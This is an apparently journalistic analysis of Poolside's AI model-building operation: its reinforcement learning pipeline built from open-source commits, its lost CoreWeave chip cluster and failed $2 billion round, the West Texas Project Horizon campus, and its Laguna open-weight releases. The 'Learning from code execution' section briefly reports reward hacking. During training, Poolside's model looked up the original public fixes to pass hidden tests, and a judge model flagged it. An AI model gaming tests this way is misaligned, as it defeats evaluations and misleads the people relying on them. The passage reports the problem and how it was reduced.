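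Kant admits it took Poolside about a year and a half to start working this way. In the first year, he says, the company built great infrastructure for "YOLO runs," or runs based on a hunch. He now says he could perfectly reproduce runs from two years ago. That is plausible for pre-training, where Poolside switched some calculations to versions that always give the same result. It is less likely for reinforcement learning, where the order in which attempts finish depends on the timing of thousands of containers. Even with a record of the original run, a rerun would probably differ in detail.

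### Learning from code execution

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a reliable way to score solutions, and open-source projects supply both. A project's history is a series of commits, each recording a change to the code. If a commit fixes a bug and includes a test for that bug, Poolside can turn the commit into a task.

Suppose a project contains the faulty median function from the earlier example, and a developer's commit corrects it and adds a test. Poolside's pipeline restores the project to its state before the commit and gives the model a description of the problem, but hides the test. The pipeline accepts the task only if the test passes with the developer's fix and fails without it. A commit that only corrected a comment would not qualify, because its tests would pass either way. Poolside started with about 236,000 commits and kept 30,000 to 60,000 tasks after applying this check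 and filtering for project popularity and code quality.

A project and its tests can run only with the right libraries and tools installed, so Poolside builds a container for each project. In May 2026 its platform covered roughly one million code repositories, up from the half million Poolside had reported earlier. AI agents increasingly write the setup instructions for projects that don't build on the first try.

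The commit tasks for any one model come from far fewer projects. According to Air Street Press, the post-training data for S 2.1 covered 409,000 environments, and the largest source of software engineering tasks was about 38,000 real commits from 17,000 repositories. In other tasks, the model had to restore deleted files, fix bugs that Poolside had planted, or install unfamiliar software.

Besides giving the pass-or-fail reward, Poolside subtracts 0.05 for each step in which a tool call causes an error. This penalty applies only to the tokens of that step, so the model doesn't learn to avoid the useful steps around it. Poolside also favors hard tasks. A task the model solves in 10% of its attempts comes up nine times as often as one it solves in 90%.

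Even when the tests are hidden, the model can find the solution online, because the projects are public. At one point in the post-training of S 2.1, Poolside flagged more than half of the attempts on the SWE-bench tests, which also come from public projects, as possible reward hacking. The model had found the original fix online and applied it. Instructing the model not to use solutions from the internet generally brought the rate below 2%. That figure includes only the cheating that Poolside's judge, another language model, could recognize. Poolside has published every attempt from its final evaluation of S 2.1, so outsiders can look for cheating the judge missed.

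Attempts at real tasks take very different amounts of time. Suppose eight run side by side, and seven finish in 10 minutes while the last takes 50. If the next round could not start until all eight were done, the GPUs generating them would be busy for only 120 of 400 minutes, or 30% of the time. Poolside therefore generates attempts and updates the model asynchronously. One group of GPUs generates attempts and adds the finished ones to a queue, which another group draws on to update the model. After every two updates, the second group sends the new parameters to the first, which takes about five seconds for M.1.

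Automatic tests make this arrangement easier because the system can score an attempt as soon as it ends, without waiting for a person or the model's next version. The drawback of the arrangement is that some attempts come from a slightly outdated model. Training can correct for this by comparing how likely the old and current versions were to produce each token. If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token counts 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 times as much in the update. Poolside caps this ratio at 5 so a few tokens can't dominate the update. It also limits the age of an attempt to ten updates, though no attempt got that old.

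### How much the factory produces

All the figures for the factory's scale and speed come from Poolside.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the cluster | 10,000 | 2025 | Rowell and Kant |
| Research and engineering staff | Fewer than 70 researchers and another 35 engineers | July 2026 | Latent Space |
| Experiments | 10,000 to 20,000 a month | July 2026 | Latent Space |
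| Start of training to release, Laguna XS.2 | 5 weeks | April 2026 | Technical report |
| Start of training to release, Laguna S 2.1 | 8 weeks | July 2026 | Latent Space |

Poolside runs roughly 150 to 300 experiments a month per researcher, more than anyone could design by hand. Scripts generate many of them. At a conference in 2025, Kant described a researcher who had used a simple loop to test 500 variations of a model's architecture over a weekend. AI agents now also write code, launch jobs and evaluate results, but people still supply the ideas.

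Most of the experiments must also be small. If all 10,000 GPUs (H200s, one generation behind Nvidia's GB300) ran only these experiments, each experiment would get 365 to 730 GPU-hours on average, or eight GPUs for two to four days. But the big training runs take a large share of the GPU time.

Poolside's release cycles used to last about six months, while XS.2 took five weeks. That comparison overstates the software's contribution, because XS.2 needed only about an eighth of M.1's computation. It has 3 billion active parameters, compared with M.1's 23.4 billion.

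The technical report's phrase "from inception to delivery in five weeks" overstates Poolside's speed because it also leaves out the preparation. Poolside finished pre-training M.1 at the end of 2025. *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1* (Kant and Warner, 2026) dates the start of XS.2's pre-training to five weeks before its release on April 28, which is late March. Poolside therefore had almost three months for experiments on the data and design before pre-training began.

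Waiting times are better evidence of what the software contributed. Poolside's old scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, sometimes took tens of minutes to place a job. The scheduler Poolside built to replace it takes less than a minute. Poolside's *The Model Factory* claims that experiments which once took weeks to schedule now run in under an hour, but this larger improvement presumably includes setup that people used to do by hand.

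Shorter cycles also make results easier to interpret. With six months between models, so many changes piled up that nobody could tell which had helped. Kant called the result "soup," according to *Building a Model Factory for Rapid Foundation Model Development*, a summary of his interview by the software vendor ZenML.

### The three-week optimizer bug

The bug that cost Poolside three weeks in its early days made training unstable. Kant's account suggests that the optimizer was Adam, then the usual choice. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients, the corrections that training calculates, and a running average v of their squares. It then changes the parameter by

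−(learning rate) × m ÷ (√v + ε)

The ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Kant recalls that the papers of the time, including those on Meta's early Llama models, used a surprisingly large ε. Poolside's training also seemed to need a large ε, and the team didn't understand why.

The size of ε matters when gradients are small. If m and √v are both 0.000001 and ε is 0.00000001, the fraction is 0.99 and the parameter moves almost a full step. If ε is 0.0001, the fraction is about 0.01 and the parameter hardly moves. A large ε can therefore stabilize training by shrinking updates, including incorrect ones caused by a bug.

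Kant no longer remembers the exact bug, but he remembers that the team didn't need such a large ε after fixing it. The high value had probably been masking the bug. Kant concludes that a team gains better intuition from working things out from scratch than from trusting a paper.

Poolside later moved most parameters to a newer optimizer, Muon, which in early tests reached the same training loss (a measure of prediction error) in about 15% fewer steps. M.1's pre-training became unstable because GPUs were summing certain gradients with too little precision. Poolside fixed this by storing the sums with more digits.

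### Is model building 90% engineering?

Kant told Latent Space that Poolside had believed from early on that "model building is ultimately 90% engineering." He argues that researchers spend their days writing code and looking at data, and that very little of the work resembles proving a theorem.

Poolside's troubles support his view. Engineers traced M.1's problems to causes such as rounding, padding and the starting values of new tokens, and none of them needed a new theory. Good tools also seem to make it easier for people to start doing research. Someone from outside the core post-training team ran the early post-training stages of XS.2, and an engineer who had worked on Poolside's agents became a reinforcement learning researcher within about six months.

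Still, Kant didn't measure the 90%, and the figure depends on what counts as engineering. AutoMixer is software, but it rests on a research idea that Poolside credits to earlier papers. Muon, the reinforcement learning algorithm and several parts of the models' design also came from outside the company. Kant acknowledges that Poolside has benefited a great deal from Chinese labs' published research. A company that is catching up can take its ideas from the literature, so most of the work left is engineering. Engineering is probably a smaller share of the work at a frontier lab, which has to find the next idea itself.

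Poolside also has a financial interest in the claim that building models is mostly engineering. If the work depended mainly on rare scientific talent, a small company whose founders had never worked at an AI lab would look like a poor investment. Good software can make up for much of that disadvantage if the claim is true, which would make Poolside's software valuable. Kant made the claim in July 2026, the month before Nvidia agreed to pay for the software. The best test would be for another company to build a strong model with the Model Factory.

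### What Nvidia could use

Judging from Poolside's descriptions of the system, a licensee could probably use some parts of it right away. The code-execution environments look easiest to take over, if the license includes them, because each container holds everything a project needs and its tests work the same way for whoever runs them. The pipeline that turns commits into tasks would be useful to any company that trains coding models, and so would AutoMixer.

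Titan should also run well on Nvidia's clusters. Poolside trained the Laguna models entirely on Nvidia hardware, and Titan relies on Nvidia's libraries for communication between chips and for matrix arithmetic. The surrounding systems would take more work to move. Poolside wrote its scheduler for its own cluster, for example, and keeps its checkpoints mainly in Amazon's cloud storage.

Other parts depend on the people who built them. Kant compares the Model Factory to Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer. He says someone who had spent a decade there from the early days could rebuild it, but a visitor who walked in today would have "no chance" without knowing the decisions behind it. The Model Factory's records show which settings Poolside used in a run, but not necessarily why someone chose them or what they had learned to avoid. This may be one reason Nvidia wanted staff as well as software.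 It offered jobs to 109 people, close to the roughly 105 researchers and engineers Kant counted in July, though the two groups may not be the same people.

Nvidia trains its own Nemotron models, so it must already have some version of most of these parts. Its Megatron-LM library, from 2019, splits large models across GPUs, and Poolside cites it for one of the methods Titan uses. Nvidia also promotes what it calls an AI factory. CNCF's *Building an AI factory on Kubernetes* (2026) quotes the description "infrastructure for the full AI lifecycle." In September 2026 Nvidia's *Data Center / Cloud* blog published a guide to testing GPU clusters before a job starts, much as Poolside does, and in November Nvidia published another on tracking what runs on a cluster.

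The overlap is probably greatest in training code and cluster management, where Nvidia has the most experience. Nvidia likely has more to gain from the containers, the tasks and the way Poolside has connected everything. But those connections would be hard to keep if Nvidia took the system apart. For example, if it replaced Titan with its own training code, its engineers would have to make that code log every run in the same record, or researchers could no longer trace a model back to its data.

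## The compute plans and the failed $2 billion round

In October 2025 the Model Factory ran on about 10,000 H200 chips. Kant valued this computing power at $150 million to $200 million a year, according to TBPN Digest's *Poolside's Eiso Kant on securing 40,000 GB300s from CoreWeave* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave that month. On October 15 Poolside and CoreWeave announced two plans that would have given Poolside several times more computing power.

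One was a contract for CoreWeave to supply more than 40,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips within a few months. The other was Project Horizon, a 2-gigawatt data center campus that Poolside would develop in West Texas, with CoreWeave renting the first part. CoreWeave's press release described the two separately, but later accounts often merge them. TBPN Digest, for example, describes the Texas site as supplying 250 megawatts in December 2025. December was the start date for the chips, which must have been meant for a building elsewhere, since the Texas site had no buildings.

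### The contract for 40,000 chips

The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which followed Hopper, the H200's generation. Each rack in the version CoreWeave promised holds 72 chips, so 40,000 chips would fill about 556 racks. The chips in a rack have very fast connections between them, which allow larger models. Kant told Latent Space that moving from Hopper chips to GB300s means moving from a model of one trillion parameters to one of five or six trillion. Laguna M.1, which Poolside was training on H200s that fall, has 226 billion parameters.

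The early start date was also valuable because, according to TBPN Digest, GB300s were sold out through 2026 and well into 2027. CoreWeave had some because it had acted early. Data Center Frontier's *How CoreWeave and Poolside Are Teaming Up in West Texas* (2025) recounts CoreWeave's claim to be the first cloud company to install them, in July 2025.

Neither company published the price. At Kant's figure for the H200s, $15,000 to $20,000 per chip per year, 40,000 chips would cost $600 million to $800 million a year. The actual price was probably higher because GB300s are faster. Poolside had raised $626 million over three funding rounds, most of it a year earlier, and it already had a 10,000-chip cluster to pay for.

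So Poolside had signed up for a cluster that it could not afford without new investors. The announcements did not indicate this. In a post quoted by the American Public Power Association, Warner and Kant wrote that the agreement "secures both our immediate and long-term compute needs."

### The site and its power supply

Project Horizon was to occupy 568 acres next to Longfellow Ranch in Pecos County, more than 25 miles from the town of Fort Stockton. The Mitchell family, which made its money in oil and gas, owns the land. The campus would cover about two-thirds the area of Central Park, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Million Dollar Way's *Horizon In The Permian* (2025) largely reproduces. (Some accounts give the site half a million acres, which must be the size of the ranch.)

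The land is beside a major natural gas hub in the Permian Basin, the busiest oil and gas region in the United States. Poolside planned to generate its own electricity on site by burning the gas, an arrangement the industry calls "behind the meter." The Real Deal's *Nvidia-backed firms plan massive West Texas AI data center* (2025) describes this as unusual in an industry where access to power had become a bottleneck. A campus with its own power plant can start work without waiting for a utility to connect it to the public grid, which can take years.

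The plant would use aero-derivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive generators. They are smaller than the turbines in an ordinary gas plant, so a developer can add them a few at a time. Catalytic equipment would remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, batteries would smooth swings in demand, and a grid connection would serve as backup.

Estimates of the eventual power supply varied widely. Kant spoke of six gigawatts of gas generation on site, three times what the campus needed. Others put the maximum above ten gigawatts and added 2.5 gigawatts of wind and solar. These numbers are best read as what the location might support someday. By June 2026, a public tracker listed only one definite generating unit, of 250 megawatts, and its construction had not begun.

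### From a 2-megawatt hall to a 2-gigawatt campus

Builders normally build a data center's shell first, then install the power and cooling equipment, then the computers. This takes years and thousands of workers on site. Poolside wanted factories to make the electrical, cooling and computing units while crews prepared the ground. Flatbed trucks would deliver the units, and workers would join them into halls of 2 megawatts each, enough for about 1,000 chips.

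Each hall would have independent power and cooling, so the first 1,000 chips could start training or serving models as soon as their hall was connected, while crews placed the next one. In a conventional building, the first chips might have to wait until the whole structure was finished.

The campus was to grow in eight phases of 250 megawatts. Dividing by the size of a hall gives these totals:

| Part of the campus | Power | Halls | Chips |
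|---|---|---|---|
| One hall | 2 MW | 1 | 1,000 |
| First phase, for CoreWeave | 250 MW | 125 | 125,000 |
| Further capacity reserved for CoreWeave | 500 MW | 250 | 250,000 |
| All eight phases | 2,000 MW | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The chip counts are upper limits because CoreWeave described the first phase as 250 megawatts of gross power, which includes electricity for cooling and losses in the wiring. If those took a fifth of the total, 200 megawatts would remain, enough for 100 halls and 100,000 chips. At the same 2 megawatts per 1,000 chips, the separate 40,000-chip cluster needed about 80 megawatts.

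The Wall Street Journal reported that completion was expected in the first quarter of 2027, about 17 months after the announcement. That date can only have applied to the first phase of 125 halls, because placing all 1,000 by then would have required Poolside to install nearly two a day from the day of the announcement. Even the first phase, at one hall every four days, was ambitious for a company that had never built a data center.

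BitcoinEthereumNews.com's *Poolside, backed by Nvidia, to build $16 billion gas-powered AI data campus* gives a price of $16 billion for two gigawatts, which is $8 million per megawatt, or $2 billion for the first phase. That price can't include the chips, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that rate, two fully equipped gigawatts might cost $100 billion.

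### CoreWeave as tenant

In Texas, Poolside would have reversed its usual relationship with CoreWeave by becoming its landlord. CoreWeave would have leased the first 250 megawatts for 15 years, brought in chips and operated them. Poolside expected to use some of that computing power and let CoreWeave sell the rest.

The lease mattered to Poolside for more than the rent, because developers borrow against the payments promised by a project's first large customer, known as the anchor tenant. Without that tenant, Poolside would have only a piece of ranch land and a design. Lenders who would not risk $2 billion on a two-year-old startup with little revenue might lend against 15 years of payments from a listed cloud company.

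Poolside's founders presented CoreWeave's lease as settled. CoreWeave wrote that it would provide the 40,000 chips, but only that it planned to become the anchor tenant.

### Kant's argument for owning buildings

Kant said Poolside, which had fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, was going into construction because the scarce input in AI was the "powered shell," a building with electricity and cooling in place, ready to receive chips. He argued that the Permian Basin had plenty of gas and a company with money could order chips, but neither was of any use without somewhere to plug the chips in. He told the Wall Street Journal that what mattered was a company's "ability to deliver data centers," not its "headline numbers of gigawatts."

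He cited lead times as evidence. A year earlier, a lab could find 50 megawatts within six to nine months. By October 2025, a lab that wanted 250 megawatts had to sign a 15-year lease worth several billion dollars and then wait 18 to 24 months. Only hyperscalers, giant cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft, could commit to that. A startup that kept renting would be last in line each time it needed a bigger cluster, so Poolside decided to develop its own site. It argued on its blog that a company must control its infrastructure to control its future, Data Center Frontier reported.

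If GB300s were sold out into 2027, chips were scarce as well as buildings, and an empty powered shell would not have helped a lab that had not ordered any chips. The lease terms Kant described were a problem mainly for companies without much money, since hyperscalers faced the same shortage of buildings and could still sign leases.

### The $2 billion round and Nvidia's condition

Poolside was already seeking the money when it announced the two plans. On October 15 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was raising $2 billion at a valuation of $14 billion. On October 30 Bloomberg gave the valuation as $12 billion before the new investment, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to invest up to $1 billion in AI startup Poolside* (2025), which matches the Journal's figure once the $2 billion is added. The new investors would own one-seventh of a company that had been valued at $3 billion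 a year before.

Bloomberg reported that investors had committed more than $1 billion, including about $700 million from existing shareholders. Chang wrote in *Nvidia reportedly considers up to US$1 billion investment in AI startup Poolside* that the hedge fund Magnetar was also in talks to join. Part of the money was for Nvidia GB300s.

Nvidia's share would start at $500 million and could rise to $1 billion if Poolside met its fundraising targets. Nobody published the targets, but suppose, as an invented example, that Poolside had to raise $1 billion from other investors. If it did, Nvidia would also invest $1 billion, completing the $2 billion round. If the others invested only $900 million, Nvidia would invest $500 million, and the round would total $1.4 billion, $600 million short of the goal.

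Poolside would get half of Nvidia's money only if the rest of the round was going well. This was a sensible way for Nvidia to avoid becoming the largest backer of a company that nobody else wanted to fund, but other investors could reason the same way and wait.

In October 2025, Nvidia was still discussing an investment of up to $1 billion in Poolside, half of it conditional, in a round that never closed. Later articles, including TNW's, overstate this by saying that Nvidia committed the money then. Nvidia eventually invested $1 billion as part of the August 2026 agreement.

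### How Poolside lost the cluster

Poolside told its investors in the August 2026 letter that, at the end of 2025, it had six weeks to raise the $2 billion to pay for the 40,000 chips. "We didn't close it in time, and we lost the cluster," the company wrote.

Two billion dollars for 40,000 chips is $50,000 each, which would cover about 2.5 to 3.3 years of rent at the H200 rate. CoreWeave had therefore probably asked for a large payment in advance, or for proof that Poolside could cover the whole contract. Such demands are not unusual. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes smaller cloud companies that have asked for up to 100% of a contract's value up front, at least on one-year rentals.

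The six weeks can't cover the whole fundraising, because the round was already under way on October 15, eleven weeks before the end of the year. They were more likely the final stretch, from about mid-November, when a payment deadline had been fixed and Poolside had to collect the promised money.

The sources also differ on the start date. In October Warner and Kant wrote that the chips would come online "beginning in December 2025," but according to the letter, the cluster would come online in January. CoreWeave would not have switched on all 556 racks in one day, so it may have planned to start the first racks in December and have the full cluster running in January. The schedule may also have slipped by a few weeks. Either way, the money was due around the turn of the year.

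The fundraising failed months before the August 2026 agreement. Some later summaries place the failure only days before it, probably because they confuse the date of the letter with the date of the events it describes. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reading of the letter, puts the fundraising window at the end of 2025. The Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through* had already reported in April 2026 that the round had stalled.

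That article gives a somewhat different reason for the split with CoreWeave. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Poolside could not bring the first cluster of chips online by CoreWeave's deadline, and that the companies then ended their contract. The late 2025 deadline was probably for the chips, since the buildings that Poolside owed CoreWeave as its landlord at Horizon were not due until 2027. Most likely Poolside could not start the cluster because it could not pay for it, and the sources and the letter describe the same failure. CoreWeave said only that the companies had chosen "different paths for their own strategic and timing reasons."

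### Why investors held back

Four people told the Financial Times that Poolside struggled to convince potential investors that it could train models as sophisticated as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The public could not use its malibu model, and pre-training of Laguna M.1 finished only at the end of the year. Poolside wanted the $2 billion to train a better model, but investors had to decide before anyone outside the company could test a Laguna model.

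In 2024 Poolside raised $500 million largely by persuading people that AI would keep improving. By late 2025 most investors believed that, and the harder question was why Poolside would be among the winners. Kant described the same change to Latent Space, saying that investors now disagree about whether a few companies will control AI or others can still break in.

Poolside might have been able to afford a smaller cluster. In the letter, it told investors that it could have built a model to rival the frontier with 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s. At $50,000 a chip, those would have cost $500 million to $1 billion, no more than investors had reportedly committed by the end of October. Poolside hasn't publicly explained why it didn't get a smaller cluster. CoreWeave may have been unwilling to divide the one it had, or the commitments may have depended on the full round closing. The estimate of 10,000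 to 20,000 chips is also untested, and Poolside gave it while explaining to shareholders how close it had come to the frontier.

### Were powered buildings really the bottleneck?

Kant's argument has held up well as a description of the industry. CoreWeave agreed in April 2026, when its representative was asked whether chips or power would limit AI more over the next four years and said the company's binding constraint was powered shells, according to TBPN Digest (2026). Customers were still renting chips about six years old, which suggests they took whatever was already plugged in.

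One indication of compute prices is Anthropic's August 2026 agreement to pay $45 billion for the use of one 460-megawatt building in West Virginia, which the developer, Nscale, hoped to open in 2027. Google and Microsoft had also been in talks for space at the site, according to *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026).

The argument explains much less about what happened to Poolside. The 40,000 chips came with a building, power and a company to run them. Poolside had found scarce computing capacity but lost it because it could not raise $2 billion. The Information's view that capital had become the main bottleneck fits this case better.

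The two shortages are connected. When powered buildings are scarce, their owners can insist on long leases and advance payment, and they can quickly replace a customer who is late. CoreWeave had little reason to give Poolside more time if other labs wanted the same racks. For a startup, the shortage of buildings therefore mostly means that it needs more cash. Kant's account of lead times supports this, since he had said that only hyperscalers could sign the leases.

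Horizon was supposed to get Poolside out of this position, but developing a campus takes even more capital than renting a cluster and longer to pay off. It also could not have helped in time, because even with every phase on schedule, the Texas campus would have had no computing capacity available in January 2026.

By August, Poolside thought money was no longer the only obstacle. It told investors that next year's frontier models would need a cluster "far more than an order of magnitude larger" than the 10,000 to 20,000 chips it had once needed. That means more than 100,000 to 200,000 chips, which would draw at least 200 to 400 megawatts at Horizon's ratio of power to chips. A lab of Poolside's size could not find that much free capacity, even with $6 billion coming in. Kant's argument does apply here, but only because Poolside had missed the cheaper chance.

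### Horizon without CoreWeave

CoreWeave's tenancy ended with the rest of the partnership. In January 2026 Poolside moved the campus into a separate business, Poolside Infrastructure Company (PIC). The Financial Times reported that the aim was to appeal to different investors. People who finance buildings generally want steady rent with land as security, not a share in an AI lab that may fail.

Poolside then looked for a new partner among the big cloud providers and held talks with Google, hoping for commitments that would support building 400 megawatts of capacity. By April, a person familiar with Google's position said the talks were no longer active. Poolside still expected Google or another "stronger and better partner" to step in, according to a person who knew its strategy. The newspaper did not name the other cloud providers, and Google and Poolside declined to comment.

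Work on the site continued on a small scale. Satellite images showed crews leveling the ground in March, according to Hoodline's *Remote West Texas AI Fortress Swears It Won’t Drain Fort Stockton Dry* (2026). PIC also tried to win over the county, where people worried about water. It promised to cool the chips with a closed liquid loop and to use no more water a day than two acres of irrigated alfalfa. It also offered local hiring, training with Midland College and subsidized housing for staff. Activists and some county officials remained skeptical, and several Texas counties were considering moratoriums on data centers.

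The size of the project has become hard to pin down:

| Date | Size | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2 GW | Whole campus, in eight phases | American Public Power Association |
| April 2026 | 400 MW | Capacity Poolside hoped Google would support | Financial Times |
| June 2026 | 250 MW | Gas power unit, before construction | Hoodline |
| August 2026 | 1.2 GW | Data center that PIC "is building" | TNW |

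Poolside Infrastructure Company (2026) described Horizon as a 400-megawatt data center in a press release on August 17, 2026. That same month, the project tracker Cleanview listed a 500-megawatt first phase as planned. Built In Chicago's company profile, *Poolside Infrastructure Company*, still gave the full 2 gigawatts. Some of these figures may describe a first phase and others the eventual campus.

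PIC's own figure of 400 megawatts is the most reliable guide to what it was trying to build. It matches the capacity Poolside had discussed with Google, so PIC may have kept the design from those talks. At $8 million per megawatt, the buildings and power would cost about $3.2 billion. PIC's chief executive, Robert Bonar, spoke in the August release of helping to "power frontier AI models," but the company did not announce a tenant.

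Horizon had no taker, which is odd in a market where Anthropic would pay $45 billion for a building that had not opened. The most likely reason is that Poolside had no powered shells to offer. It had land, nearby gas and a construction method it had never used at this scale, and it had just lost its anchor tenant. A hyperscaler in a hurry would want more certainty about the opening date. Poolside had not yet used Horizon to demonstrate the ability to deliver data centers, which was Kant's own standard.

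### The chips that remained

Poolside kept the Model Factory running after losing the GB300s. It still had its H200s, and it used 4,096 of them to pre-train Laguna S 2.1. Fluidstack, another company that supplies AI computing power, also named Poolside among its partners in a job advertisement, *Site Manager, Datacenter Operations* (2026). How much capacity Poolside got from Fluidstack is not public.

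In July 2026 Kant was still telling Latent Space what he would try "once we move to Blackwell GPUs," so Poolside had not replaced the cluster more than six months after it fell through. The cluster's 40,000 GB300s would have increased Poolside's total from about 10,000 chips to 50,000, and each GB300 is faster than the chips it already had.

The lost cluster would have let Poolside pre-train much larger models, but it would not have sped up reinforcement learning in the same proportion. Pre-training divides well over a large cluster because a lab has an almost unlimited supply of text to process in parallel. Reinforcement learning has a limited number of tasks, and a lab can attempt only so many at once before larger batches stop helping. Kant called reinforcement learning his biggest bottleneck in calendar time and said he could not shorten it by adding GPUs.

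Poolside also kept scaling up. On July 14 it started training a new medium-sized Laguna model, much larger than M.1, in a run scheduled to last 39 days. The run would have ended around August 22, within days of the news of the Nvidia agreement.

In the spring, Warner and Kant still hoped to revive the funding round. They planned to offer a model to the public through an API by the end of April, and they wanted it to be good enough to persuade Nvidia and the venture capital firms to resume talks.

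## The Laguna models and the move to open weights

On April 28, 2026, Poolside released Laguna M.1, the model that Warner and Kant had planned to offer through an API, along with the smaller Laguna XS.2. XS.2 was the first Poolside model whose weights anyone could download.

### Why Poolside changed its mind

Kant's earlier company Sourced was open source on principle, but Poolside was not. On its early website, Poolside said it wanted to be the first company to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Kant told Latent Space that "we never really thought about open source again" until the beginning of 2026, when he and Warner took up the subject.

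Kant explains the move to open weights by imagining a science fiction novel he might have read in 2015, set in 2035, after the arrival of AGI. In the novel, some time after ChatGPT, the world chooses a path on which a handful of companies create all the intelligence. Kant thinks that novel would be a dystopia. He would rather live in a world with 100 companies building large general-purpose models than in a world with five, "even if I was one of the five."

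He also thinks new labs have to start soon, because newcomers may no longer be able to catch up once AI speeds up its own development enough. He urges researchers who think they could build a lab to quit their jobs and compete with him.

Publishing weights is an odd way to get to 100 companies, since Kant says that weights don't let the recipient recreate the model, and firms could run Laguna without learning to train one. But companies can use open weights as a starting point for further training. Cognition, the startup behind the agent Devin, built its SWE-2 model by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a score of 73.0% on the coding test DeepSWE, up from K3's 68.5%. Cognition got a model close to the frontier without paying for pre-training, though it depends on another developer continuing to publish weights.

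Kant said opening the weights was easy "because we were not at the frontier," where too much capital is involved and too many expectations have built up. The funding round that had just failed, which he doesn't mention, probably mattered too. If it had succeeded, new shareholders who had paid $2 billion for a seventh of the company might well have wanted its best model kept behind an API. Poolside also had few paying users to lose and an obvious use for publicity, because investors had doubted its models when nobody outside the company could test them.

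The founders gave more practical reasons in public. Kant and Warner wrote in April that the Western open-weight ecosystem was still at an early stage, and that Poolside would improve fastest if it gave its work to people who would challenge it. By July Poolside was also making a commercial case. Developers were moving to open-weight models, most of the good ones were Chinese, and several American labs were putting their best systems behind closed APIs. Poolside already sold to defense and government agencies, which were very unlikely to use a Chinese model.

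Kant opposes restricting open models at their current level of ability. He fears that early rules would protect incumbents, as he believes the ban on cigarette advertising protected the big tobacco companies, and he admits that this argument serves his own interest. He also accepts that some future model will be so easy to misuse that it shouldn't be released freely. One of his interviewers objected that a government or a lab can loosen restrictions later but can't undo a release. This is a serious problem for open weights in particular, because Poolside can't recall files that people have already copied the way it can switch off an API.

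### Four releases in three months

Poolside released the Laguna weights in stages. It released XS.2 under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that allows commercial use and modification. M.1 was at first available only through an API, although small teams at startups and universities could request the weights. Poolside had pre-trained M.1 the year before, and the founders described it as their most capable model but a generation behind XS.2. On June 18, Poolside also published the weights for M.1's base model and post-trained versions.

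Poolside released Laguna XS 2.1 on July 2 to test an improved training recipe on a model the same size as XS.2. It matched M.1, which is about seven times larger, on SWE-bench Multilingual. Nvidia added XS 2.1 to its hosting site on July 15, according to NVIDIA's *Laguna XS 2.1* (2026). On July 21, Poolside released Laguna S 2.1, its best model, and published the weights the same day.

The 2.1 models use OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation license written for AI models. According to Air Street Press, the license sets no revenue thresholds or branding conditions. Kimi K3's license, by comparison, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models once their revenue passes $20 million.

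The April scores below come from two secondary sites, PulseAugur and EarlyTerms' *Laguna XS.2*. The others are Poolside's own figures from July.

| Date (2026) | Release | Total / active parameters | License | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 28 | XS.2 weights | 33.4B / 3B | Apache 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified 68.2%, SWE-Bench Pro 44.5% |
| April 28 | M.1, API only | 225.8B / 23.4B | Weights on request | SWE-bench Verified 72.5% |
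| June 18 | M.1 weights | 225.8B / 23.4B | Apache 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual 63.1%, SWE-Bench Pro 49.2%, Terminal-Bench 2.1 44.9% |
| July 2 | XS 2.1 weights | 33B / 3B | OpenMDW-1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 33.4%, DeepSWE 0.3% |
| July 21 | S 2.1 weights | 117.6B / 8.5B | OpenMDW-1.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual 78.5%, SWE-Bench Pro 59.4%, Terminal-Bench 2.1 70.2%, DeepSWE 40.4% |

### Inside Laguna S 2.1

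S 2.1 has 48 layers. Twelve use global attention, which lets a token draw on all the preceding text. The other 36 use a sliding window that covers only the last 512 tokens. M.1 used global attention in every layer, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*.

The windows save memory. While a model writes, it keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token that a layer may still need. If all 48 layers were global, the cache would need 48 × 262,144 ≈ 12.6 million entries at the default limit of 262,144 tokens. S 2.1 has 12 global layers and 36 with 512-token windows, so it needs 12 × 262,144 + 36 × 512 ≈ 3.2 million, about a quarter as many. If each entry is the same size as in XS.2, the cache takes up about 6.5 gigabytes instead of 26. Information from far back in the text can still reach every later layer, because about every fourth layer has access to the whole text.

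Poolside advertises a context of up to a million tokens, but its model card, *Laguna S 2.1-FP8* (2026), recommends the 262,144-token setting and warns that quality may drop with the longer one. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 121 gigabytes, according to the card. That would nearly fill a DGX Spark's memory, so running the model on one requires the more compressed version. Kant says the model generates 30 to 40 tokens a second on a Spark.

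Pre-training of S 2.1 began on May 22 on 4,096 H200 chips. Poolside used the same pre-training data as for XS 2.1 but changed the model's size, fixed some faulty training code and adjusted small parts of the recipe. Poolside said in its press release that S 2.1 took less than four weeks to train "end to end," but Kant said on July 15 that the finished model had come out about ten days earlier, a little over six weeks after May 22. The four-week figure probably leaves out some of the post-training.

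S 2.1 was the first model for which Poolside ran reinforcement learning in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Its predecessors used 16 bits for most of this work. FP8 arithmetic runs faster and the numbers take half the space, but they are less precise. From 1 up to 2, the common version of FP8 has eight values, spaced 0.125 apart, while the 16-bit format has 128. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to rounding because the chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model need to compute matching probabilities for each token. But faster arithmetic was worth the added difficulty because this was the stage that Kant could not shorten by adding GPUs.

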